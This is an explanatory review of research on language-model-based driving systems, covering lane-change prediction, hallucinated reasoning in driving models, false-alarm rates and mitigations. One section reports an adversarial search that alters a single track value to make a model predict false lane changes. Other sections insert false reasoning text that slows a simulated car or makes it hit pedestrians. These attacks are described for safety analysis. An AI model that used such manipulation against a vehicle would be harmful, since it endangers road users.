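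The predictions themselves were accurate, and they beat those of two conventional neural networks by the widest margin when the lane change was still some way off. The scores below are macro-F1, the balanced measure that Winter and colleagues also used for speed.

| Time until the vehicle crosses the lane line | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | Transformer network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 s | 98.5% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
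| 1–2 s | 98.9% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 2–3 s | 98.1% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| 3–4 s | 93.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| All | 97.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% |

Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored only 21%, so its skill came from the motorway data and not from general knowledge of driving.

Peng and colleagues also created 240 dangerous situations, such as a vehicle braking hard in the lane that the target is entering. They report that the model coped well, but they support this with illustrated examples and give no error rate. The danger in these situations comes from a neighbouring vehicle, so this test does not show whether the model would mistake the lane change itself for an emergency.

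*SAM-LLM* (Cao, Shi and Xu, 2025) reported 98.73% accuracy on 2,766 highD samples, using a smaller Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The model made 35 errors, and in 17 of them the vehicle was staying in its lane. But it predicts as the vehicle crosses the lane line, when a lane change is already well under way. Two versions of the earlier method, retrained for comparison, scored 98.6% and 98.8% on the same samples, so the high accuracy is probably due more to the timing than to the new design.

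The new design could still help distinguish an ordinary lane change from a swerve, because it predicts how long the move will take. For a lane change, the model outputs the duration, the sideways distance, the initial sideways speed and the change in forward speed, instead of a list of future positions. In the standard formula that Cao and colleagues adapted, a vehicle moving a distance *W* sideways in *D* seconds has a peak sideways acceleration of 2π*W*/*D*². A 3.5 m move therefore peaks at 0.9 m/s² if it takes five seconds and 5.5 m/s² if it takes two.

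Cao and colleagues did not test this use. They give three to six seconds as the typical duration of a lane change. A two-second swerve would be unlike the examples the model was trained on, so its predictions could be poor.

### What happens when the tracks are wrong

Drone recordings make the task easier than it would be on the road. A drone has a clear view of the whole carriageway, and highD gives each vehicle's position and speed 25 times a second. A self-driving car has to work with blocked views and tracking errors. Both models were also trained and tested on highD alone, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would work on other roads.

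Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, tested how much a single wrong number affects a model's predictions. They rebuilt Peng and colleagues' model, at first without the written reasoning, and altered one value, such as the speed or distance of one neighbouring vehicle, by up to 10%. In one test they picked the value and the error at random. In the other, a search program tried different alterations over several rounds and kept those that damaged the prediction most, as an attacker might.

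Random errors lowered the F1 score from 92% to 91%, while targeted errors lowered it to 81%. The unaltered model had recognised every vehicle that stayed in its lane, but under attack it recognised only 76% of them and wrongly predicted a lane change for the other 24%. Wang and Liu repeated the attack on three other versions of the model.

| Model | F1 before attack | F1 under attack | Lane-keeping vehicles recognised under attack |
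|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 92% | 81% | 76% |
| Same model, shorter fine-tuning | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Same model, with written reasoning | 95% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 90% |

The model with written reasoning instead missed more left lane changes. The share it recognised fell from 91% to 70%, although it still recognised every vehicle that stayed in its lane. The same attack method can therefore make one model report manoeuvres that did not happen and another miss real ones, and the F1 score alone does not show which kind of error occurred.

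The random errors resemble everyday sensor noise more than the targeted ones do, which is mildly reassuring. But real sensors can get several values wrong at once or miss a vehicle entirely, whereas Wang and Liu altered only one value at a time. They also used only 1,000 samples and describe their results as preliminary.

### General-purpose models watching video

A VLM has to infer from images the information that the motorway models received as numbers. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) built FSU-Bench, a set of questions about what happens next in 150 nuScenes recordings. They gave each of 13 models seven front-camera images covering three seconds, along with the ego vehicle's recent path.

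One question was whether the ego vehicle would change lanes within a stated interval. The models scored between 81.5% and 97.5%, but these scores may not be comparable to the results on highD. Two models tied at exactly 97.5%, and none did better, even when Gong and colleagues added predicted images of the future. The most likely explanation is that "no lane change" was the right answer 97.5% of the time and these two models always gave it.

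If so, the lower scores give a rough idea of how often the other models predicted lane changes that never happened. The percentages fit a total of 600 questions, of which only 15 would have involved a real lane change. Llama 4 Scout got 111 wrong. At most 15 of those errors could concern real lane changes, so if all its answers were valid, it predicted at least 96 false ones, or about one in six of the uneventful cases. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 predicted at least 27, or about one in twenty. However, these are false lane changes by the ego vehicle, not false emergencies involving another car.

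The models did much worse on questions about other vehicles. When asked which of eight directions the nearest moving vehicle would be in, they were right 14.0% to 32.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Five models tied at 14.43%, which suggests that they, too, were repeating a single answer. When asked whether the gap to that vehicle would shrink, grow, stay the same, or shrink and then grow, the best model was right 39.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

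Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since the questions cover up to 12 seconds into the future and other drivers may not yet have decided what to do. Gong and colleagues did not report how well people answer the same questions.

In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) tested both people and more than 25 general-purpose VLMs. They showed them short sequences of driving images and asked seven multiple-choice questions about what was happening. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% correctly. The paper gives the human score as 65% in one place and 62.5% in another. Three people viewed collages of still images, the models' main format, and scored 54%, 57% and 63%. Five others watched animations and scored between 62% and 65%.

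The 65% is therefore the best individual score, from someone who watched animations. The people who viewed collages averaged 58%, almost the same as the best model. That average is uncertain because one collage viewer has the same result in every column as someone who watched animations, which may be a copying error. Without that collage viewer, the average falls to about 56%.

The models' scores varied widely by question. Most models could tell whether the ego vehicle was moving and whether there was a traffic light. Their F1 scores ranged from 7% to 25% on the ego vehicle's acceleration, compared with 27% to 40% for people, and from 8% to 33% on its direction, compared with 27% to 58% for people. People's low scores suggest that some of the labels may be wrong, since the labels came from written captions rather than sensors. Only one of the seven questions involved another vehicle. It asked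 whether the ego vehicle was following one, and the best model scored 63%.

Extra images helped in this test, unlike in the speed test by Winter and colleagues, although the benefit levelled off after three or four. Average accuracy was also higher with images one second apart (59.2%) than with images 0.2 seconds apart (50.7%), probably because closely spaced images look nearly the same. But one-second spacing is a drawback for spotting emergencies, since a two-second swerve would appear in only two or three images.

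The most lopsided answers come from *MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026), which used cameras mounted on motorcycles in Indian traffic and asked models to choose which of seven manoeuvres the rider was making. Two small VLMs, InternVL2.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B, chose "right turn" or "right lane change" for over 80% of the clips in every class, including clips of the rider going straight or stopping. Showing them more of the manoeuvre did not change this. Alpamayo 1.5 chose "U-turn" for 43% to 83% of the clips, depending on the class.

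Paturkar and colleagues read the general-purpose models' answers and found them correctly formatted, so misunderstood instructions do not explain the pattern. The clips were also possible to judge, since five people who saw the first half of each manoeuvre were right 79% of the time on average. The best model without extra training scored 32% on the same clips.

Stronger models tended to misread lane changes as more routine than they were. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a vision-language model trained on driving data, reached 60% accuracy when shown the whole manoeuvre but never recognised a right lane change. It labelled most lane changes as riding straight. Paturkar and colleagues suggest that a lane change filmed from a motorcycle appears as only a small sideways shift, which is easy to miss.

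All the labels describe the rider's own manoeuvres. Other vehicles' manoeuvres may well be harder to read, because another car's lane change alters only part of the picture, whereas the whole picture moves when the rider turns. On the other hand, footage from a shaking camera in dense traffic is harder to interpret than motorway footage. The list of answers also had no "emergency" option. If it had, a model that favours one answer whatever the clip shows might have chosen "emergency" for nearly every clip or for none, and we could not tell which from its accuracy on the seven existing classes.

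The general-purpose models in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so current models may score higher.

### When the question is about danger

*DRAMA-X* (Godbole, Gao and Tu, 2025) is more relevant to false emergencies because it tested judgements of both intent and risk. Its 5,686 street scenes from Tokyo cover only pedestrians and cyclists, and the models saw one image per scene. Even when given everyone's true location, the best model averaged 41.7% on two questions about which way each person was moving. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. The low score is not surprising, since the models saw only still images.

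The risk results show that a model can label more scenes risky without getting better at telling risky scenes from safe ones. About 97% of the scenes were labelled risky, so a model that always answers "risky" gets an excellent F1 score. Godbole and colleagues therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of risky scenes a model labels risky and the share of safe scenes it labels safe. The models scored between 46% and 57%, where chance is 50%.

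GPT-4o had an F1 score of 28.5% when asked directly to judge risk. When the system first described the objects in the scene and their likely movements, and then judged the risk, the score rose to 91.6%, but balanced accuracy fell from 57.0% to 52.5%. If F1 refers to the risky scenes, these figures imply that GPT-4o went from flagging about 17% of risky scenes to 87%, and from wrongly flagging about 3% of safe scenes to 82%.

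There were only about 170 safe scenes, and the results don't concern lane changes. Still, they support the suspicion that a model's false alarm rate depends heavily on the prompt.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate model can raise mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. As a made-up example, suppose 10 out of 10,000 lane changes are real emergencies, and a model recognises 99% of those but also misreads 1% of the ordinary ones as emergencies. It would raise about 100 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

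The model would raise about 10 correct alarms (0.99 × 10) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,990). About 91% of its alarms would be false, even though it would classify about 99% of all lane changes correctly. A model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every emergency, so overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the two models. For half the alarms to be real, the first model could misread only about one in a thousand ordinary lane changes.

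On a test with equal numbers of emergencies and ordinary lane changes, the same model would raise 99 correct alarms for every false one, which would hide the problem.

The test by Peng and colleagues has a similar imbalance. Two thirds of their samples came from the four seconds before a lane change, but such periods make up only about 1.4% of driving time in the full highD recordings. The recorded vehicles made 5,600 complete lane changes, so these periods add up to about six hours. The vehicles covered 45,000 km in total, or about 450 hours of driving at an assumed average of 100 km/h.

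The model recognised about 97% of upcoming lane changes and wrongly predicted one for 3.3% of the vehicles that stayed in lane. In ordinary traffic, about 140 of 10,000 randomly chosen moments would come shortly before a lane change, and the model would recognise about 135 of them. It would also predict about 325 lane changes that were not about to happen. By this estimate, roughly seven in ten of its predicted lane changes would be wrong, despite the 97% score.

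A car would also judge the same lane change more than once. A model that checked twice a second would make ten judgements during a five-second lane change. If each judgement had a 1% error rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The errors would probably be correlated, because a model that misreads one image is likely to misread the next, so the true figure would be between 1% and 10%. Over 10,000 lane changes, the model would misread between 100 and almost 1,000 as emergencies.

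## How does a wrong reading turn into a wrong manoeuvre?

A false reading does harm only if it changes how the car moves, which depends on how closely the car's movements follow the language model's text. In a text-fed system like DiLu, the model's reply is the decision, so a false emergency affects the car at once unless another component overrides it. The effect is harder to predict in VLAs. In Alpamayo 1.5, for example, the component that produces the car's path also uses the camera images and the car's recent speed, so the written reasoning may have little influence on the path.

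Researchers can measure that influence by replacing the text, keeping every other input the same, and comparing the resulting paths. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs did this with three VLAs. They also counted how often the models' reasoning included made-up details. One of their scenes is the closest documented case to a misread lane change.

### A stationary car described as overtaking

The three models were ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues ran them in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear weather with no background traffic. The one important feature in each scene was a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The language models that checked the reasoning for invented details were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and they decided by majority vote. On 200 samples, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with a human's,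 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In one scene, a stationary car in the next lane was not in the way, so the ego vehicle only had to drive past. The table shows how often the reasoning included something invented.

| Distance to the stationary car | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 30.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
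| 10–20 m | 39.4% | 39.7% | 11.7% |
| Under 10 m | 2.2% | 34.5% | 21.7% |

ORION mostly described extra vehicles that weren't there. The two Alpamayo models mostly described the real car as doing something it wasn't, as in "a white sedan is overtaking in the left lane". When the stationary car was in the self-driving car's lane, neither Alpamayo model's output included a made-up vehicle or action, probably because a car blocking the road leaves little doubt about what to do.

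These percentages are shares of all the reasoning texts at each distance, including those that did not mention the car. At 10 to 20 m, Alpamayo R1 mentioned the car in 57% of its texts. If everything the model invented at that distance was about the car, about 70% of the texts that mentioned it were wrong about it. The same calculation for Alpamayo 1.5 at under 10 m gives about 27%.

The models may have chosen overtaking in particular because they ignored the order of the images. As the ego vehicle passes a stationary car, that car grows larger in the image and slides out at the side. In reverse order, the same images show a car coming in from the side and pulling ahead, as an overtaking car does. Winter and colleagues found that several general-purpose VLMs largely ignored image order, and a driving model with the same weakness could confuse the two sequences. Nguyen and colleagues did not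 test this explanation.

As in the motorway example, the car is real and its position is correct, but the model invents what the car is doing. Overtaking is routine, though, so the model hallucinated an intent but not an emergency. The car was also standing still, not changing lanes, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether these particular sentences changed the ego vehicle's path.

### Replacing the reasoning

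Agreement between a model's text and the car's path doesn't show that the text controls the path, because both can respond to the same images. Nguyen and colleagues measured this agreement, and the result was misleading. ORION's stated intention was compatible with its change of speed along at least 74% of the road in every type of scene. Alpamayo 1.5 often did worse. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, it held its speed in all but one of 2,125 comparisons, whether its stated intention was to speed up or slow down. These figures suggest that ORION's reasoning steers the car and Alpamayo's does not, but replacing the text gave the opposite answer.

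For Alpamayo, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with one of their own and had the model process it as its own output. They kept the images, the speed history and the random numbers used to generate the path the same. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same method. Alpamayo's path did not change, and ORION's changed by less than 2 mm.

They then drove Alpamayo 1.5 along an empty urban road in a closed-loop test, inserting the same sentence at every step. The table shows how far the model was from its normal progress, averaged over seven runs.

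| Inserted text | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stationary car is blocking the lane | 2.1 m behind | 10.2 m behind | 20.1 m behind |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane | 1.6 m behind | 7.7 m behind | 14.9 m behind |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | No difference | No difference | 0.2 m ahead |

The cameras showed an empty road throughout, so the false text alone slowed the car. The 20.1 m figure has a 95% confidence interval of 17.1 to 23.0 m, and the 0.2 m gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

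The slowing was substantial but not violent. A car that brakes steadily at *a* for time *t* travels *at*²/2 less than it would at constant speed, so losing 20.1 m in 5.9 seconds takes an average deceleration of about 1.2 m/s² (2 × 20.1 / 5.9²). That is roughly a quarter of the 5 m/s² that UN Regulation No. 157 uses to define an imminent collision risk. The simulated cars drove at no more than 8.5 m/s, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the model would brake on a motorway.

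Alpamayo R1 has the same architecture, but the false sentence about a car shortened its planned progress over the next two seconds by only 7 cm, compared with 39 cm for Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA built the newer model on a stronger vision-language model, trained it on more data and used reinforcement learning to tie its reasoning more closely to its actions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the larger response to the reinforcement learning, although their comparison cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

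### When the false text is the model's own

Researchers supplied the false text in those tests, but Alpamayo 1.5 produced its own on an empty suburban road. Its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that were not there, and the car got stuck and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a sentence saying the road was clear, the car finished every time.

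This is the best evidence so far that a model's own inventions can produce a wrong manoeuvre. However, the unfamiliar images may instead have disrupted both the text and the path, with the car stalling mainly because of the images themselves. The replacement test counts against this explanation, since the car drove on even though the images stayed the same. But an instruction to accelerate might have got the car moving whatever had stopped it. Inserting a neutral sentence, such as one about staying in lane, would have been a better test.

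### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

ORION writes its reasoning as answers to three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. Nguyen and colleagues took answers that ORION had written when it braked and inserted them at other moments on the empty urban road. Over nine runs, this shortened the distance ORION planned to travel in the next three seconds by 0.43 m on average. Shuffling the words shortened it by 0.42 m, and replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's answers on that route, shortened it by 0.82 m.

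The original answers recommended keeping speed and following the lane. Answers that called for braking made the car drive faster. With false text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, it averaged over 8 m/s in closed-loop tests, compared with 6.45 m/s normally.

ORION's path therefore depends on the text, but nobody could predict how from reading it. A false sentence about a swerving car might slow ORION, speed it up or have no effect. The developers trained ORION on images from CARLA, so unfamiliar surroundings do not explain this unpredictability.

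### False reassurance

False text can be as harmful when it hides a danger as when it invents one. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles on the simulated road and continually inserted the sentence about a clear road into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. The self-driving car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect and the self-driving car stopped every time. The unaltered model always stopped in all these situations.

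The researchers conclude that text can override the cameras when an obstacle is visually inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view. They ran four trials in each condition, so the point at which this changes is uncertain. The result also gives little reason to expect the cameras to prevent false emergencies, because an empty road contains nothing as conspicuous as a stopped car to contradict the text. In the earlier test, the car slowed even though the lane was plainly empty.

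### Does the effect hold on real footage?

NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models mainly on real driving footage, so CARLA's computer-generated images differ from most of their training data. The text may have more influence than usual when the visual information is poor. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the Alpamayo effects as an upper limit, though they expect effects in the same direction elsewhere. Several later studies tested the models on real footage, and most found a weaker effect.

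In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in 349 real driving events. One edit changed a nudge to the left around a truck into a nudge to the right. Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 3.28 m on average.

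With real images, changing the meaning of the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.48 to 0.64 m, depending on the type of edit, or 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The end of the path, 6.4 seconds ahead, moved by about 2 m. ORION again behaved differently. Reversing the meaning of its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while deleting the text moved the path by 0.18 m.

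Theodoridis and colleagues came closer to testing a false emergency. They took text that Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 had written for scenes with a pedestrian or car inserted two seconds ahead. They then gave the models this text with the original footage, in which the road was clear, and checked whether the models would brake hard enough to have avoided the obstacle if it had been there. The text helped much less than seeing the obstacle did. When the obstacle was visible, text written for it led to safer paths than text written for the empty road. But even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models remained on course to collide in most cases.

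This suggests that a false sentence about an obstacle would seldom cause an emergency stop on familiar-looking roads. It doesn't rule out milder unnecessary braking, because the test measured collisions, not how much the car slowed.

The strongest evidence against the reasoning text having a large effect comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed Alpamayo 1.5's inputs one at a time on 120 clips of real driving in the United States. Removing the record of the car's recent speed affected planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning text had the smallest effect of any change tested.

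They also ran a test in CARLA with a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead, turning it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the model did not plan to stop any sooner, and its planned distance grew by 0.41 m. Some of that small increase may be reasonable, since a vehicle standing across the lane takes up less of the lane's length. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text.

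In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 several texts that called for incompatible behaviour, and its path stayed the same. They tried this on only one scene, so the result shows that the text can be irrelevant to the path, but not how often it is.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the 20.1 m, because the text-swapping tests on real footage each examined single plans, and the effect on a single plan was small in CARLA too. The false sentence about a blocked lane shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned progress over two seconds by 0.39 m. When the model drove with that sentence in place, it fell 2.1 m behind in the same time, more than five times as far. The slowing probably accumulates through the car's speed history, which Cercola and colleagues found to be the strongest influence on the next plan. Each false text would slow the car a little, and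 the slower speed history would then make the next plan slower too. If that is right, tests of single plans understate the danger of a false reading that persists. Repeating the closed-loop replacement on real or reconstructed footage would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

There is also weak evidence that a model's own errors go together with dangerous paths. *Drive the Thoughts* assessed 150 pairs of texts and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. It rated 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. One, for example, described a car in the next lane as being directly ahead in the same lane. The path was unsafe in 8 of the 50 cases with unreliable text (16%) and 9 of the 100 with reliable text (9%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and some link is to be expected because seven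 of the unreliable texts themselves proposed an unsafe manoeuvre.

### Explainable or robust?

Nguyen and colleagues infer a trade-off from their results. Reasoning that controls the car can show people why the car acted, but errors in that reasoning also reach the steering and brakes. Giving the reasoning little influence reduces the damage from its errors, but then it no longer explains what the car did. They argue that neither design is both explainable and robust, and suggest either catching hallucinations before they affect the planned path or limiting how far the text can affect safety.

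The comparison between Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 supports this. The path of the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, follows the meaning of its text more closely, and false text slows the car more. ORION is a weaker example of the robust design because nonsense text still changed its path considerably. The path also ignored the meaning of the text, so the text could not explain it.

Alpamayo 1.5 may not get the full benefit of the trade-off either. In CARLA, false text slowed it on an empty road and led it to hit pedestrians. On real footage, it often wrote that it should stop for an inserted pedestrian and then braked too little to avoid a collision. A driver or investigator who relied on that text would have believed the car was stopping.

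In text-fed systems such as DiLu, the model's reply determines the car's action, so it is a good guide to what the car will do. But the reasons given in the reply may not be what led the model to choose that action.

### Which wrong manoeuvres have researchers observed?

If the model in the motorway example wrongly concludes that the other car is swerving around an obstacle, it might brake hard or do something else. The table lists the main possible responses and whether anyone has seen a driving model make each mistake because of false text.

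| Wrong manoeuvre | How a false emergency could lead to it | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | The model expects the other car or the obstacle to block its path | Partly: false text slowed a simulated car, but at about 1.2 m/s² |
| Hesitating or stalling | The imagined hazard keeps returning, or the model keeps changing its mind | Yes, in simulation: Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck while describing imaginary speed bumps and animals |
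| Swerving | The model copies the other car's supposed escape | Partly: some models swerved when a prompt described a changed scene |
| Pulling over | The model decides that the road is blocked, or that the other driver has an emergency and needs room | No |
| Abandoning a lane change | The model decides that the lane it is entering is unsafe | No |

No study has produced any of these by showing a model an ordinary lane change that it misread as an emergency.

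In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues gave 13 models, ten of them built for driving, real street scenes with a description of a change, such as a traffic light turning red, and asked them to predict a suitable path. Some kept to their original path, some defaulted to stopping and some swerved wildly. The descriptions came from the prompt, not from the models' own misreadings, but a model that overreacts to a sentence in its prompt might also overreact to one it wrote itself.

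It is also doubtful that a VLA would swerve in the direction its text gives. Manalu and colleagues looked at 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5's unedited reasoning mentioned moving left or right. The path ended on the stated side in 71 of them (46%), about what chance would give. But AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset.

That 46% may be too harsh, because the test measured which side of the starting point the path ended on, which can depend on a bend in the road. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts*, the text called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 m to the right because the road curved right, but relative to the lane the car had moved 1.5 m to the left, as stated. Manalu and colleagues' test would count this as a contradiction. AutoVLA may have scored better partly because more of its stated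 directions were turns at junctions, which move a car much further sideways.

Pulling over and abandoning a lane change are missing from the evidence partly because Alpamayo 1.5 seldom or never writes about them. *Drive the Thoughts* tried to collect examples of every type of decision in NVIDIA's classification and found none of either manoeuvre. If a model almost never proposes pulling over, its text is unlikely to make it pull over by mistake. Other designs may differ, such as the system by Dong and colleagues, which has a label for drivers dealing with an emergency.

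The ego vehicle's own lane changes deserve more attention because only 16 of the 42 texts in *Drive the Thoughts* that proposed one were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about staying in lane. Reasoning about lane changes often depends on where the lanes lead and whether there is a gap, and Alpamayo 1.5 often got these wrong. Such errors could lead it to start a lane change for a bad reason as easily as to abandon a good one. One text proposed moving left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

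Hesitation could also come from reasoning that keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo's text sometimes alternated between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next. In the motorway example, if the model alternated between a lane change and a swerve, the car might brake, release the brakes and brake again, and the driver behind would be unsure what it was going to do.

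### What unneeded braking does to the car behind

Whether unneeded braking causes a crash depends largely on the gap to the car behind. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 30 m/s misreads the lane change and brakes to 18 m/s. The driver behind, also travelling at 30 m/s, reacts 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard to the same speed.

The car behind repeats the ego vehicle's speed changes 1.5 seconds late, so it gains 1.5 m for every 1 m/s the ego vehicle loses. A slowdown of 12 m/s therefore shrinks the gap by 18 m. A 30 m gap shrinks to 12 m, but a 15 m gap is too short to prevent a collision. With the 15 m gap and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the car behind hits the ego vehicle 2.5 seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking, at a closing speed of 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

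At 30 m/s, a car covers 15 m in half a second and 30 m in one second. A driver who kept the recommended two-second gap of 60 m would still have 42 m left.

The gap shrinks by the same 18 m however hard the two cars brake, provided they brake equally hard. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind at only 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 12² / 2 × (1/4 − 1/6) = 6 m, which leaves 6 m of the original 30. Reaction time has a larger effect, since an alert driver or an automated car that responded in half a second would lose only 6 m of the gap if it braked as hard as the ego vehicle.

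The slowing that Nguyen and colleagues measured would be less dangerous than the braking in this example. A car that decelerates at 1.2 m/s² for 5.9 seconds slows by about 7 m/s. With the same reaction time, the gap shrinks by about 10 m, so the cars would not collide even with the 15 m gap. This assumes that the model would respond the same way at motorway speed, and that the driver behind would notice gentle braking as quickly as hard braking.

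The false reading also has to last. Braking at 6 m/s², the car takes two seconds to slow by 12 m/s, which spans 20 consecutive plans if the model makes ten a second. If the model misread the lane change in only one plan and the car then stopped braking, it would slow by at most 0.6 m/s and the gap would shrink by 0.9 m. With a 15 m gap behind it, the car could slow by almost 10 m/s before a collision became unavoidable on these assumptions, so the system has about 1.7 seconds to correct the mistake.

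## Can training and better inputs make the reading more reliable?

If the model read a lane change correctly, the car wouldn't need to correct a mistake within 1.7 seconds. Developers can try to prevent misreadings by giving the model better information, choosing among several of its descriptions, or changing its training. Researchers have tried all three on driving models and mostly report gains. But they scored the models on captions, answers about objects and distances, planned paths, or collisions, and never on what another driver intended, so applying the results to false emergencies means extrapolating.

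### Supplying speeds and positions as text

Since VLMs judge other vehicles' speed poorly from images, an obvious fix is to measure the speed with other sensors and put it in the prompt. In the motorway example, the prompt could include "car 7, 35 m ahead, gap closing at 2 m/s, moving sideways at 0.7 m/s". The sideways speed would let the model tell the lane change from the two-second swerve.

*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with positions. The researchers' software finds the objects mentioned in a question, estimates their distance from the camera, and lists their coordinates in the prompt. On questions about images from three driving datasets, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 56.7% to 73.2%, compared with 85.3% for people. GPT-4o's error when estimating distances fell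 from 19.2 m to 7.4 m.

The questions about motion were hypothetical, such as whether a car would get closer to another if it drove north, so the test doesn't show whether the list helps a model read real movement. The software also estimated the coordinates from images, which makes them a poor basis for calculating speed. If two estimates half a second apart are each wrong by 1 m in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 4 m/s, twice the actual closing speed in the motorway example.

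Radar and a good tracker would do better, but the model would probably rely on them even when they were wrong, since VLMs given a false speed for the ego vehicle tended to repeat it whatever the images showed. The prompt also has to contain the right quantity. When Winter and colleagues supplied the ego vehicle's true speed, the best score for other vehicles' speed was 44.7%, barely above the 43.3% from images alone. A developer should therefore supply the other car's speed, and preferably the closing speed too, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

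With accurate numbers, the model would have no grounds for calling the lane change urgent. But the numbers wouldn't show why the driver changed lanes, so the model could still make up an obstacle.

### Emphasising the relevant part of the image

Another approach is to make the model use its images better. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tests Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method that needs no retraining, on five models. It uses the model's attention (roughly, how much weight the model gives each part of the image) to emphasise the regions that seem to matter for the question.

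They used four sets of questions, with clean images and with images that had added glare, fog, motion blur or lens blotches. The table shows accuracy on clean images for three of the models and three of the question sets, with the change due to the method in brackets. The last column is the most relevant to lane changes, because an answer counts as correct only if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading is within 10°.

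| Model | French driving theory test | Questions about nuScenes scenes | Distance and heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% (+3.2) | 42.1% (−0.2) | 18.1% (+6.0) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% (+0.5) | 44.5% (−4.0) | 11.7% (+3.3) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5% (+7.4) | 50.0% (+8.0) | 9.5% (−4.1) |

The method adds no information about motion, and Mammen and colleagues give this as the reason for Alpamayo's loss in the last column. It can't be the whole explanation, because the other two models improved on the same questions. The gains on the driving theory test may also come partly from the runs with the method allowing answers up to four times as long.

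The study also measured whether the models' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. If it were, a planner could ignore doubtful readings. On the nuScenes questions, Gemma4-E4B was right 38.0% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 54.7 percentage points on average, almost certainly because it was far too confident. On the driving theory test, Visual Evidence Augmentation made Alpamayo 1.5 more accurate but made its confidence less reliable.

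### Looking up past driving

In *Hybrid-Driving* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, a more structured memory of past driving than DiLu's. They tested the model on a simulated motorway.

At each moment, their software finds the shortest time to collision in each of four areas: ahead, behind, and in the lanes to the left and right. It grades each area from 0 (4 seconds or more) to 4 (less than 1 second), with a separate code for an empty area. In the motorway example, the merging car's area would get a 0. If the tracker reported the car's speed as 8 m/s instead of 28 m/s, the time to collision would be 1.6 seconds and the grade would rise to 3.

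To fill the memory, the researchers let a simulated car act at random for about 100,000 frames in each traffic setting and recorded which situation followed each action. When the system drives, it finds the most similar stored situation and, for each action, averages the risk of the situations that followed. For example, if braking led to a situation with a risk of 0.9 in 30 cases and 0.3 in 70, its risk would be (30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.48. Hand-written rules then remove unreasonable actions, and GPT-3.5 chooses from the rest, given their risks.

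The table shows the share of 40 runs, each lasting 30 decisions, that ended without a collision.

| System | Four lanes, density 2 | Five lanes, density 2.5 | Five lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| With the memory | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
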